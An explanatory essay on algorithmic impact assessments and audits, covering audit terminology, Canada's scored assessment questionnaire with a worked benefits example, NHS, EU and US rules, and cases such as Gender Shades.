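# External algorithmic impact assessments and audits: who should conduct them, and the expertise and standards they require

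## What algorithmic impact assessments and audits are

An algorithmic impact assessment is a structured study of whom an AI system may affect, how, and what the people responsible for it will do about those effects. Organisations usually do one before putting a system to use and repeat it later. An algorithmic audit is a check of a system, or of the organisation behind it, against stated criteria that ends in a reported conclusion. Both exist for everyday systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and for the most capable general-purpose models, called frontier models.

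Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024) observe in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* that, amid a rush of new legislation, people use "risk assessment" and "conformity assessment", or "compliance" and "auditing", as if they were interchangeable. Anyone who commissions such work has to distinguish these terms, because a buyer who asks for the wrong one will get work that doesn't answer their question, even if it is done well.

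### One hiring tool, four kinds of work

Suppose a software company, the vendor, sells a tool that reads job applications and ranks the applicants. A hospital wants to buy it to decide whom to interview.

An assessor making an impact assessment would first ask what the applicants could lose from a low ranking, whether they would know that software had ranked them, and how they would fare if the hospital's recruiters kept reading the applications themselves. The last question is included because most impact assessments measure an effect against some alternative, including doing nothing. The assessor would then give the hospital a document listing the likely effects, the steps to reduce them, and the people responsible for each step. The assessor might also conclude that the hospital should not buy the tool.

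Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability*, a 2021 study by a US research institute, distinguishes impacts from harms. In its hiring example, the impact is a difference in an algorithm's error rates for men and women, and the harm is unfair exclusion from the job. An impact is a measurable stand-in for a harm, and somebody has to choose it. An assessor who compares only men with women will miss the nurse whom the tool marks down for spending ten years looking after a parent. Assessors therefore have to identify the harms before they choose what to measure.

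Data & Society points to a "specification dilemma," in which a system can do harm both when it fails and when it works exactly as its designers intended. Faulty face recognition has led to wrongful arrests, while accurate face recognition can frighten people away from a demonstration. The hospital's tool could likewise do harm by reproducing the choices of past managers very accurately.

A model evaluation is narrower. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI systems or of the organisations that run them. For the hiring tool, a technician might run several thousand old applications through the software and count how many men and women it selects for interview. Suppose it selects 40 of every 100 men and 30 of every 100 women. These results are useful, but they don't include a judgement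 about whether the tool is acceptable.

An auditor reaches a verdict by checking a system against requirements, which have to exist before the audit begins. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the vocabulary that two international standards bodies publish for this kind of work, describes an audit as gathering relevant information and evaluating it objectively "to determine the extent to which specified requirements are fulfilled". If the hospital had required the lower selection rate to be at least four fifths of the higher one, the tool would fail, because 30 divided by 40 is 0.75. If the only requirement were that the vendor keep records of its training data, the same tool might pass, and it would be true in both cases that an auditor had examined the software.

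An audit can also examine the vendor, for example by checking whether it retests the software after each update or whether a claim in its brochure is true. Brundage and colleagues call the checking of a specific claim "verification", and they treat an audit of a frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable general-purpose models) as a combination of verification and evaluation. An audit provides assurance, which is the degree of confidence that those who rely on it are justified in having. An auditor who reruns the tests provides more assurance than one who accepts the vendor's own figures.

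Certification is a formal statement by an outside body that a product, organisation or person meets a standard. The hospital would see the certificate but probably not the assessment behind it. ISO's *Conformity assessment*, a guide for general readers, explains that ISO does not certify anything itself, so a company that wants a certificate against an ISO standard must go to a separate certification body. Each certificate has a scope, and the body that issued it can suspend or withdraw it. ISO/IEC adds that a statement of conformity is not by itself a legal guarantee.

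These kinds of work inform one another. The impact assessor will want the technician's numbers, and Data & Society expects the records of companies' internal audits to make up much of any serious impact assessment.

### First, second and third parties

Researchers classify audits by the auditor's relationship to the auditee, the organisation whose system or practices are being examined. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of people and firms in the field, describes the three usual categories. The auditee's own staff conduct first-party audits. For example, Amazon found in an internal review that its experimental hiring algorithm discriminated against women, and abandoned the project, according to press reports in 2018. Contractors conduct second-party audits, and outsiders who have no contract with the auditee conduct third-party audits. In one third-party audit, journalists at ProPublica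 analysed a score that predicts reoffending and showed that it wrongly flagged Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white defendants.

The labels have already caused one public dispute. Pymetrics, which sells software for screening job candidates, hired academic researchers to audit the software. They examined its code, tested it on deliberately biased data, and published their methods and results. By the scheme above, this was a second-party audit, and a fairly open one. But pymetrics marketed it as a "third-party audit", although the company had funded the study and several of its employees were co-authors. Many researchers objected in an open letter.

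The company had some precedent for its wording. ISO/IEC also uses the terms first, second and third party, but defines them differently. A third party must be independent of the product's provider and have no interest in the product as a user. To be independent, it must be free from the provider's control, but it can still accept a fee. ISO/IEC adds in a note that the three labels should not be confused with the parties to a contract. A second party has a user's interest in the product, and examples include buyers, consumer groups and regulators. When applied to the hospital's tool, the two schemes agree less often than one might expect.

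| Who examines the hiring tool | Research label | ISO/IEC label |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor's own staff | First party | First party |
| A consultant who acts for the vendor and under its control | Second party | First party |
| An independent audit firm that the vendor hires | Second party | Third party |
| The hospital, as buyer | No settled label | Second party |
| A regulator or consumer group with no contract with the vendor | Third party | Second party |
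| An academic with no contract and no use for the tool | Third party | Third party |

The third row causes most of the misunderstanding, because laws tend to follow the standards bodies. Skadden's law-firm summary, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), reports that large frontier developers in Illinois will have to "retain an independent third party" for a yearly audit, from 2028 at the earliest. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, which describes the bill before the governor signed it, explains that the developer hires and pays the auditor, though the payment may not depend on the result. Brundage and colleagues use "third-party" in the same broad way.

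Both usages are acceptable, but the research labels are more informative for readers of an audit report because they show whether the auditee was also the client. When a company or statute uses the term "third-party audit", readers need to know who signed the contract and who paid. Terzis and colleagues analysed British and European platform law using the statutes' own division into internal and external audits instead of the research labels.

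### Who answers to whom

An audit of the hiring tool involves several people and organizations, and a weakness in any one of them affects the others. The auditee may be the vendor that built the software, the hospital that uses it, or both. This distinction is easy to overlook, but it matters because the vendor controls the ranking, while the hospital decides how many applicants to interview and whether a recruiter may overrule the software. The assessor examines the auditee and writes the report.

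An assessor may itself be assessed by an accreditation body, which formally recognises that an organisation is competent to audit or certify others. ISO/IEC notes that an accreditation body's authority can come from government, contracts or market acceptance. The European Union has a related institution called the notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated to carry out the product checks EU law requires. Under the EU's AI Act, some applications need a notified body to audit the provider's compliance documents. Accreditation and oversight of assessors are less developed for frontier models. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues were still proposing an accreditation programme and an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the board that oversees company auditors in the United States.

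The regulator may set the criteria, receive the report, or punish an auditee that ignores it. The applicants have the most at stake in the ranking, but they usually have no contract with any of the other parties and no copy of the report. HireVue, another seller of candidate-screening software, hired the audit firm ORCAA, which reviewed its documents and interviewed people inside and outside the company. According to *Who Audits the Auditors?*, HireVue then put the final report behind a non-disclosure agreement, and critics accused it of misrepresenting the findings. Applicants could not easily check whether the critics were right.

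### Where the practice came from

Algorithm audits have two precedents. One is the compulsory financial audit, required in the United States under the Securities Act of 1933 and later the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The other is the audit study, a social science method in which researchers might send employers matched applications that differ only in the applicant's apparent race or sex and compare the replies.

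Impact assessment comes mainly from environmental law. Since 1970, the National Environmental Policy Act has required US federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before starting them. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, written for the AI Now Institute, Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018) applied that model to the software that public agencies use to make decisions. They built on a slightly earlier proposal about predictive policing by the legal scholar Andrew Selbst.

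Their procedure begins before the agency commits to a system. The agency publishes its own definition of an "automated decision system", then discloses each system's purpose, scope and start date. It assesses the risks of inaccuracy, bias and harm to particular communities, and proposes how outside researchers will get access once the system is running. The public then comments, and people who think the agency has concealed a system or assessed it badly can take the matter to an oversight body or a court. The agency renews the assessment on a regular schedule, perhaps every two years.

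Much of the detail addresses practical problems. A definition that is too wide would require an agency to assess its spell-checker, while one that is too narrow would leave out the software that assigns children to schools. The duty applies however an agency acquires a system, because purchasing rules don't cover gifts. The data company Palantir, for example, gave its platform to the New Orleans police free of charge, which made it less visible to the city council. Starting early gives an agency bargaining power, because it can still insist that the vendor waive trade secrecy over test results before it signs a contract.

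Under this plan, the agency makes the first assessment, partly so that its staff learn to understand what they are buying. Outsiders then review and challenge the assessment. Reisman and colleagues contrasted this with the data protection impact assessments that European law requires. Those also cover private companies, but the companies need not publish them, and they have no built-in review by outside researchers. Canada's federal government soon adopted its own assessment, based on a scored questionnaire.

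By 2021 there were enough proposals that Data & Society examined what any of them would need to work. It compared five established practices (covering the environment, municipal finance, human rights, data protection and privacy) and found ten components common to all of them, with one case illustrating all ten.

In 2014 Anadarko Petroleum applied to build dozens of gas wells on federal land in Wyoming. Environmental law was the assessment's *source of legitimacy*, and the plan to build on federal land was the *catalysing event* that made it necessary. Anadarko was the *actor*, and the *forum* was the Bureau of Land Management, which could grant or refuse the permit. Anadarko hired a consultancy as *assessor*. The *time frame* was the period before the permit decision. For the *method*, fieldworkers recorded the state of the air, soil, water, wildlife and historic remains, and the consultants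 compared the plan with a smaller one and with no construction. They graded the *impacts* by severity. The bureau gave the *public access* to the assessment statement and held a *public consultation* on it. The tenth component is *harms and redress*, meaning what people can do about damage that occurs anyway. In environmental cases they can sue, and courts have found some assessments inadequate, including the one for the Dakota Access oil pipeline.

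Although Anadarko chose its own assessor, a body outside the company would judge the study and could ask for changes or withhold the permit. Data & Society argues that this outside judgement creates accountability. It uses the scholar Mark Bovens's definition, in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A company that voluntarily audits itself has no such forum, however careful the audit.

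In 2018, by contrast, after more than half a million Rohingya had fled Myanmar, Facebook hired the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility to assess its effect on human rights there. The consultants visited Myanmar and interviewed about 60 people, and Facebook published their report although no law required it. The report did not contain the word "refugee". Nobody had the power to send it back for revision, and Facebook was free to decide which recommendations to follow.

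Two cases prove little, and these differ in more than the forum, since one study assessed gas wells in advance and the other examined a catastrophe afterward. The conclusion also follows partly from the definition. Data & Society grants that voluntary audits have important effects, and that exposure by outsiders has pushed some companies to change. Its stronger evidence comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which uses software to help child-abuse hotline staff decide which reports to investigate. Few public systems have had more scrutiny. This one has undergone internal audits, an outside fairness audit, an ethics review under contract, and a critical study by the political scientist Virginia Eubanks. The findings often conflicted because each examiner used a different method, and no body had the authority to weigh them against one another and tell the county what it must do.

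The forum for the hospital's ranking tool could be an employment regulator or a court hearing a discrimination claim. If the hospital is public, the forum could also be the council that approves its purchases, provided the council sees the assessment before it votes.

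## How an impact assessment is carried out, with a scored example

An impact assessment follows much the same steps whoever requires it. The assessor describes the system, lists the people it affects, works out with them what harms could result, rates those harms, and chooses measures to prevent or reduce them. An official then decides whether to go ahead with the system, publishes the assessment, and has it redone when the system changes. ISO/IEC 42005, an international guidance standard from 2025, covers similar steps.

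### The steps and the documents they produce

Suppose a Canadian federal department pays an allowance to people whose disability keeps them out of full-time work. About 40,000 people apply each year and wait five months for an answer. The department wants to buy software that reads the application form and the doctor's letter, then recommends approval, refusal or a closer look. An officer would make the decision.

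Some governments start with a short screening form. In New Zealand, officials fill in data.govt.nz's *Algorithm threshold assessment questionnaire* and go on to a full assessment if they answer "Yes" or "Unsure" to any question. It seems right to treat doubt as a reason for more scrutiny. If every answer is "No", an approver must sign a statement that the algorithm presents a low risk.

The full assessment opens with a description of the system: the decision it informs, the data it uses, its output, the company that built it, and what the officer does with a recommendation. It should also record why the department wants software at all. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which sets administrative rules for federal departments, requires officials to state whether they considered a process without automation and what would happen if they never deployed the system (*Text changes to the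 Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, 2025). Assessors often spoil this step by copying the vendor's brochure, which covers the software but not the office that uses it. The description should include the officer's workload, because an officer with sixty files a day will follow most recommendations.

The next step is to draw up a register of the people affected. A useful register divides applicants by how the software might treat them differently, rather than listing them all as "clients", which is the usual mistake. Separate groups might include applicants whose doctors write by hand, those whose letters are in French, and those whose illness comes and goes. The register also includes people who aren't applicants, such as carers who live on the same income and officers whose jobs will change. Canadian officials must identify any group likely to suffer the most significant negative impacts,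 and rate the consequences for people whom the system wrongly includes or overlooks.

The assessor then talks to the people on the register and logs the harms they raise, noting who raised each one. An applicant with multiple sclerosis might explain that she fills in forms on her good days, so her form makes her seem fitter than she is. A technician testing the software against past decisions would probably miss this, because past officers relied on the same forms and made the same mistake. Departments tend to hold these conversations too late, after the vendor has finished building the software, or to ask people what they think of AI in general. Walking an applicant through a refusal and asking what she would do the next morning works better.

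The ratings go into a risk register, with a line for each harm and columns for its likelihood, its severity and the number of people it would reach. For example, tests on old files might show that the software wrongly recommends refusal for 2 per cent of applicants, or 800 people a year. The assessor then splits that figure and finds that 200 of the mistakes fall on the 2,000 applicants with handwritten letters. These applicants are a twentieth of the total but suffer a quarter of the mistakes, which the average hides. Scoring likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiplying them is a bad habit, because it ranks a rare eviction (1 times 5) level with a frequent late letter (5 times 1).

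For each serious harm, the mitigation plan needs a measure, a person responsible for it, a deadline and a way to tell whether the measure worked. In the weakest plans, the measure for every harm is "an officer will review the recommendation". Changing the design is often more effective. The department could limit the software to recommending approval or a closer look, though the backlog would then shrink more slowly. If it relies on officers instead, it should count how often they overrule the software. Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft of amendments, included a duty to document such overrides, along with complaints and unexpected impacts. In the benefits case, the software wrongly recommends refusal for one application in 50. If officers overrule it on only one application in 500, they catch at most a tenth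 of these errors.

The decision whether to proceed needs its own memo, signed by someone with the power to refuse, that lists the remaining harms and the reasons for accepting them. Memos that fail usually do so because they are written too late, for example after a department has signed a five-year contract and will no longer read them with an open mind.

Publication also goes wrong when the report appears after launch or on a page that no applicant would find. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, written for a consultation, listed the timing of release among the problems with Canada's assessments. Canada's rules now call for publication before the system affects real clients.

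The last step is reassessment, which should produce a new dated version and a note of what changed. Departments often skip this step after a vendor's update because they treat the update as routine maintenance. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* calls for a new assessment after a significant modification, and perhaps new privacy, security and legal reviews. The benefits department could write the triggers for reassessment into its contract, for instance by requiring the vendor to give notice before it replaces the model.

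### Scoring the benefits system in Canada

Canada's directive on automated decisions took effect in 2019, and departments had to comply by April 2020. It covers software that supports a decision as well as software that makes one, so keeping an officer in charge does not exempt the benefits system. The department measures the system's impact with a questionnaire, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The version in use in 2026 has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77.

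The raw impact score is the sum of the points from the risk questions. The maximums in the table are real, but the benefits system and its scores are invented.

| Risk area | Maximum | Benefits system | Answers that push the score up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 22 | 12 | The programme serves disabled people, and clients have complained about it before |
| System | 17 | 8 | An outside company developed and configured the software |
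| Algorithm | 15 | 9 | The method is a trade secret and hard to explain |
| Decision | 8 | 6 | The decision concerns social assistance |
| Impact | 52 | 33 | A wrong refusal can cost someone months of income |
| Data | 55 | 28 | The software reads personal health information in free text |
| Raw impact score | 169 | 96 | |

The last two areas account for nearly two thirds of the available points. The impact questions include whether the decision's effects are reversible and how long they could last. Officials then rate severity separately for rights, dignity and privacy, health, income and the environment. None of these questions requires officials to estimate probabilities, so the department's own risk register has to supply them.

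A department deducts 15 per cent from the raw score if it earns at least 80 per cent of the mitigation points, and nothing otherwise. There are 77 mitigation points available, and 80 per cent of that is 61.6, so a department needs at least 62 points to qualify for the deduction.

Suppose the benefits department earns 4 of the 10 points for consultation and 57 of the 67 for everything else, which includes data quality, procedural fairness and privacy. Its 61 points are 79 per cent of the maximum, just short of the 80 per cent needed for a deduction. The current score therefore stays at 96, which is 57 per cent of 169 and falls in Level III, "high impact". With one more mitigation point, the score would drop by 15 per cent to 81.6, or 48 per cent of 169, and the system would fall in Level II, "moderate impact".

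Much depends on that one point. The table sets out what follows from each level, rounding percentages to whole numbers.

| Level | Share of maximum | Points out of 169 | Peer review | Final decision about a client | Approval above the programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | 0–43 | None | Software may make it | None |
| II | 26–50% | 44–85 | At least one expert | Software may make it | None |
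| III | 51–75% | 86–127 | At least one expert | A person must make it | Deputy head of the department |
| IV | 76–100% | 128–169 | At least two experts | A person must make it | Treasury Board |

The last two columns follow the 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, and the 2024 draft kept the same divisions. The government amended the directive in June 2025, partly to make senior officials more accountable, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. The peer review column follows the current guidance.

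At Level III, a person must decide each benefits claim and the deputy head must approve the system. Neither rule applies at Level II. The department in the example intends to keep its officer anyway, and if it later dropped her, it would have to redo the assessment, because the software would be making decisions it had previously only supported. But the requirement that a person decide protects the applicant, and a single mitigation answer can remove it by lowering the system from Level III to Level II. This can happen to any system with a raw score between 51 and 58 per cent. A system between 76 and 88 per cent can likewise fall from Level IV to Level III.

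The deduction can be defended as a modest incentive to put safeguards in place early. A system with the maximum raw score would still be at Level IV after it. Once the questionnaire has set the level, carrying out the measures required at that level does not lower it without a new assessment. The problem is that a department could consult nobody and still get the 15 per cent deduction, because consultation accounts for only 10 of the 77 points and 62 of the other 67 are enough.

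The rule for unknown answers is harder to defend. Officials who don't know the answer to a question must select the option with the lowest score. This is prudent for mitigation questions, since a department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm, but for risk questions it lets a department score lower by not knowing. If the benefits department has never found out how long a wrong refusal lasts, it chooses the shortest duration, while its counterpart in New Zealand would have to look further. The current questionnaire does allow "Unsure" for some questions about data, with a space to explain why.

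The department fills in the questionnaire at the start of the design phase, when many answers are guesses, and again before launch, to check that the answers match the system it built. It publishes the second set of answers on the government's open-data portal in English and French, whatever the system's impact level. Later reviews should be more frequent if the system handles many cases, operates in conditions that change quickly, or is rated Level III or IV.

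A low score can bring few requirements. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a machine-learning system in the Employment Insurance programme give a raw score of 30, a mitigation score of 29 and a current score of 30. That put the system at Level I, which required neither peer review nor notice to clients. The department used an older version of the questionnaire, so its 30 points cannot be measured against today's 169. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* describes how the government has revised the criteria and scoring over the years, and reports that the team in charge calls the tool a work in progress.

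### What the peer reviewer does

A system rated Level II or higher must be reviewed by someone who did not build it. Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* suggests allowing one to three months for this. The reviewer may come from a university, a civil society organisation, a company or another part of government. Reviewers normally need at least five years' relevant experience, though a department may accept a mix of education and experience instead. They must disclose conflicts of interest, including any earlier involvement in the project and any payment for the review. The guide also warns against two departments reviewing each other's work.

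The reviewer first compares the questionnaire answers with the evidence to confirm the impact level. If they disagree, the review stops until the department has dealt with the discrepancy. For the benefits system, the reviewer would want to see the research behind every low-scoring answer about the effects of a refusal. This check is the main remedy for the rule on unknown answers, but it misses systems that stay at Level I because of the department's ignorance, since Level I systems are not reviewed.

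After that the reviewer works through data quality, fairness, privacy, security, the model and the department's plans for running it. The reviewer should have access to the model where possible, but does not have to reproduce its results. In the report, the reviewer separates major issues, which often require substantial changes before launch, from minor ones. At Level IV the experts must produce at least two independent reports.

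The department replies to the findings, and may reject a recommendation if it gives its reasons. The report and the reply then go to the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme. The department publishes the review before launch, and may also publish its reply. If security, privacy or intellectual property concerns prevent it from publishing the review, it can publish a plain-language summary instead, with a justification.

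The reviewer can therefore embarrass a department but cannot stop it. At Levels III and IV somebody higher up can refuse approval, which comes closer to the forum that Data & Society regards as the source of accountability, though this forum is still part of the government. The directive also has limited force. Mabkhout, in *Directive*, counts directives among the instruments that lack a truly binding legal status. If a department ignores this one, the matter is between the department and the Treasury Board, which can take whatever measures it considers appropriate under Canada's financial administration law. An applicant who has lost her allowance can still challenge the refusal through the ordinary routes.

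### Patients and the NHS imaging data

Canadian officials report whether they have consulted clients or their representatives, but they can answer no. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Algorithmic impact assessment* (2022) sets out a process for Britain's National Health Service that includes a meeting for such consultation. The health service was planning a national collection of medical images called the National Medical Imaging Platform. Companies and researchers would apply to use the scans to build and test AI, and an impact assessment would be a condition of access.

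The applicants first set out what they meant to build, whom it might affect and how it could do harm, following the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Algorithmic impact assessment user guide* (2022). They then took their answers to a workshop with patients and revised the assessment based on what they heard. A data access committee read the revised assessment alongside the application and decided whether to release the images. The institute expected the completed assessments to be public, so that other researchers and patients could comment on them.

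A company might want chest scans to train software that detects pneumonia. Its engineers may list missed cases as the main harm. A patient in the workshop might ask what happens to people who cannot lie flat for a clear image, and the company would have to address that while the product was still being designed. The engineers have a strong reason to listen because the committee controls access to the scans, whereas Canada's peer reviewer has no similar power over a department.

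The same feature also limits the design. The assessment reaches only developers who need the NHS's images, and it comes early, when the applicant may not know which hospitals will use the product or how. A hospital that bought the finished software would need its own assessment. The quality of the workshop also matters a great deal, since a company could attend an afternoon session with patients and change nothing of substance, and the committee would have to read closely to notice.

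The NHS took up the idea. NHS AI Lab, the health service's AI programme, gave spring 2022 as the start of a trial, and NHS Transformation Directorate's *Governing the use of data for AI* named the National Covid-19 Chest Imaging Database as one of the collections involved. Both describe a trial in progress, which shows that the health service thought the process workable enough to try, but not whether any workshop changed a product or any committee refused an applicant. The platform was still a proposal when the institute published its design.

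### Who must do what in Europe and the United States

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act makes the organisation that uses a high-risk system, which the Act calls the deployer, responsible for assessing its impact. It applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and organisations that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. A European counterpart of the benefits department would be covered, since the Act classes software that evaluates eligibility for public benefits as high-risk. The duty was postponed and now starts in December 2027.

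Before first use, the deployer must describe the process in which it will use the system, how long and how often it will use it, the groups of people likely to be affected, the specific risks of harm to them, and the arrangements for human oversight. It must also set out what it will do if the risks materialise, including how people can complain. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees the Act, must prepare a template. The Article has no points system like Canada's and doesn't require a reviewer at any level of risk. The deployer sends the completed template to the national regulator, called the market surveillance authority, but need not wait for approval. In similar cases, the deployer may rely on an earlier assessment or on one the system's provider has made. This saves small authorities a good deal of work, but it also allows a vendor's assessment of its own product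 to replace the buyer's.

The Act's preamble suggests that deployers could involve affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations where appropriate, but Article 27 doesn't require them to. Public authorities must enter a summary of their findings in an EU database, so outsiders may learn something about an assessment they had no part in.

The US federal rules come from M-25-21, a memorandum the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It applies to "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. Software that recommended refusing a disability benefit would almost certainly qualify. Before deploying such a system, an agency must complete an impact assessment that covers the system's purpose and expected benefit, the quality of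 the data, the potential impacts, the costs, and the schedule for reassessment. An official then signs to accept the remaining risk.

The agency must also include the results of an independent review, but the reviewer can be a colleague who took no direct part in developing the system. A separate provision requires agencies to seek feedback from users and the public where appropriate. The agency's chief AI officer can waive requirements for a particular system, for example where they would seriously impede critical operations, but the agency must publish a summary of its waivers. The agency also publishes a yearly inventory of its AI uses, but it has no general duty to publish the impact assessments.

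| Scheme | Who writes the assessment | Who else must take part | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's directive | The department | From Level II, an expert, who may work elsewhere in government | The results, and the peer review or a summary |
| NHS imaging design | The developer that wants the data | Patients and a data access committee | The completed assessment |
| EU Article 27 | The organisation using the system | Nobody, though a regulator receives the result | A summary, if the user is a public authority |
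| US memorandum M-25-21 | The agency | A reviewer, who may work in the same agency | An inventory entry and a summary of any waivers |

Only the NHS design guarantees that outsiders take part. Canada's rules require an expert from Level II upward, but the department can choose a public servant from another office, and the European and American rules can be met without anyone from outside. Under any of the three government schemes, the applicant with multiple sclerosis could find out that software had processed her form without anyone having asked her how she fills it in.

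## Why outsiders are needed, and which outsiders can do what

Most of the rules described so far let an organisation assess its own system or choose a colleague to review it. The case for using outsiders rests on four claims: companies have reasons not to find or publish faults; their staff miss harms that affected people know about; the public has little reason to believe a company's verdict on itself; and some of the information needed to check that verdict is too sensitive to publish, so a trusted outsider has to read it. Some of these claims are better supported than others, and they call for different kinds of outsider.

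### Reasons to leave a fault alone

A company that builds frontier models competes on capability and speed while deciding whether its own product is too risky to release. Brundage and colleagues argue that this pressures safety teams to narrow their reviews or approve a model early. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compares AI auditing with audit systems in fields such as finance, health and environmental protection, and lists findings that AI companies did not welcome. Google dismissed researchers on its AI team and blocked critiques of large language models, which later proved central to its product plans. Facebook reportedly suppressed its researchers' warnings about bias and misinformation.

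Self-assessment can also go wrong when nobody suppresses findings. American forensic laboratories use software to judge whether a suspect's DNA could be part of a mixed sample from a crime scene. Each laboratory must first run its own tests to establish which kinds of sample the software can handle. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) examines five of the resulting reports. The laboratories avoided describing errors as failures, and none used the errors to set limits on the software's use. Jin and colleagues attribute this to a loosely worded standard. But the laboratories also had an incentive to avoid setting limits, since federal courts have excluded DNA results that fell outside a laboratory's own limits.

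Companies do have reasons to look for faults, including lawsuits and lost customers, and Amazon dropped its hiring algorithm after an internal review. Those reasons are strongest for faults that customers would notice. The hospital that buys the ranking tool will complain immediately if the software crashes, but a rejected nurse may never learn that software ranked her. Companies therefore have the least reason to look for faults when the people harmed are not the people paying. An outside firm that hopes for repeat business has a similar conflict of interest, so hiring one solves only part of the problem.

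### Harms that insiders miss

Raji and colleagues point out that companies making policing software pay most attention to the police who use it, although residents of the policed areas may want something quite different. They add that internal auditors sometimes concentrate on whatever is easy to measure. Critics say Twitter, Facebook and HireVue did this by promoting their work on fairness while giving less attention to harder questions about privacy, misinformation or whether the product worked at all.

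In 2020, Twitter's users noticed while using the site that its software for cropping photographs often favoured white faces over Black ones, a fault that the engineers had either missed or not acted on. The users began testing the software in public. Twitter then published the code and held a contest in which outsiders looked for biases in it, a response that *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) commends.

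This is good evidence for involving affected people, but weaker evidence for hiring an audit firm. The firm's staff may know no more than the vendor's engineers about applying for a job after ten years of caring for a parent. Insiders can also ask people about their experience, as the NHS workshops required companies to do. Outsiders add the ability to raise a harm that the company does not want to discuss.

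### How Gender Shades changed the products it tested

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) is a well-documented case of outside pressure changing AI products. It tested three commercial products, made by IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, that guess from a photograph whether a person is male or female. In two existing sets of test photographs, about 80 and 86 per cent of the people were lighter-skinned, so a product could score well while failing many darker-skinned people. The researchers assembled a more balanced set and used the products as any outside software developer could. Error rates reached 34.7 per cent for darker-skinned women but no more than 0.8 per cent for lighter-skinned men.

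The researchers sent their results to the three companies in December 2017 and named them publicly two months later. All three soon released new versions. In August 2018, a follow-up audit repeated the test and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between each product's highest and lowest group error rates.

| Company | In the first audit? | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
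|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4 |

The publicity likely pushed the named companies to act, and naming three competitors together probably helped, since none would want to be the last to improve. But this was not a controlled experiment. Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they may have improved too, from a worse start. The named companies may also have tuned their products to the kind of photograph in the test.

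A narrow audit can also lead companies to fix only what it tested. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) later tested 189 algorithms on a different task, deciding whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. When IBM tried to improve its data, it created a new problem by collecting photographs from the website Flickr of people who had never agreed to appear in a face-recognition dataset.

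The audit also influenced the official testers. Raji and colleagues point out that NIST had tested face recognition regularly for years without comparing demographic groups. It made that comparison only after Gender Shades.

### Believing a company and keeping its secrets

IBM ran its own version of the Gender Shades test on its new product and reported an error rate of 3.46 per cent for darker-skinned women. The outside follow-up found 16.97 per cent. IBM had counted only answers its software gave with more than 99 per cent confidence, while the outsiders counted every answer. Both figures may be accurate, but a customer who saw only IBM's would have had a poor idea of how the product handled difficult photographs.

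Clearview AI, which sells face recognition, claimed that its system had tested as "100% accurate" for every demographic group under a method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation. Even if correct, the figure had no bearing on how Clearview had obtained its photographs, which was the subject of legal action in several places.

A careless company can publish the same claims as a careful one and spend less doing so. Brundage and colleagues expect outside audits to help customers tell the two apart, but that depends on how much of the audit customers can see. *Who Audits the Auditors?* cautions that, without widely used standards, a claim that a product has passed an audit is hard to verify, whoever the auditor was.

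Companies have good reasons not to publish everything. Developers of frontier models withhold details that could help somebody build a weapon or defeat a safeguard. They may also keep their most dangerous systems for internal use, where no customer can test them. Brundage and colleagues propose that independent experts read the confidential material and publish conclusions that others can rely on. There is some evidence that this works, since the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then addressed. However, we cannot tell from these successes how many problems the institutes missed.

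Limiting access to a few vetted experts helps protect secrets, but the evidence on missed harms supports admitting many people whom no company would vet. A single assessor is unlikely to meet both needs.

### What insiders do better

Before *Outsider Oversight*, its lead author, Deborah Raji, helped write a guide for insiders. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart et al., 2020), written mostly by Google employees, describes an audit that a company's own staff conduct while their colleagues are still building the product. Outsiders usually arrive after launch, when the system has already affected people. They can often see only its outputs, whereas insiders can examine the training data and unfinished versions. Insiders can also talk to the engineers every day, and their findings can lead managers to cancel a launch.

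The method has five stages, which the paper illustrates with an imaginary photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles. In the scoping stage, the auditors review the booth's purpose and ask whom it might harm. In the mapping stage, they work out who is building it and list the ways it could fail, such as not photographing autistic customers or people from cultures where formal portraits are taken without a smile.

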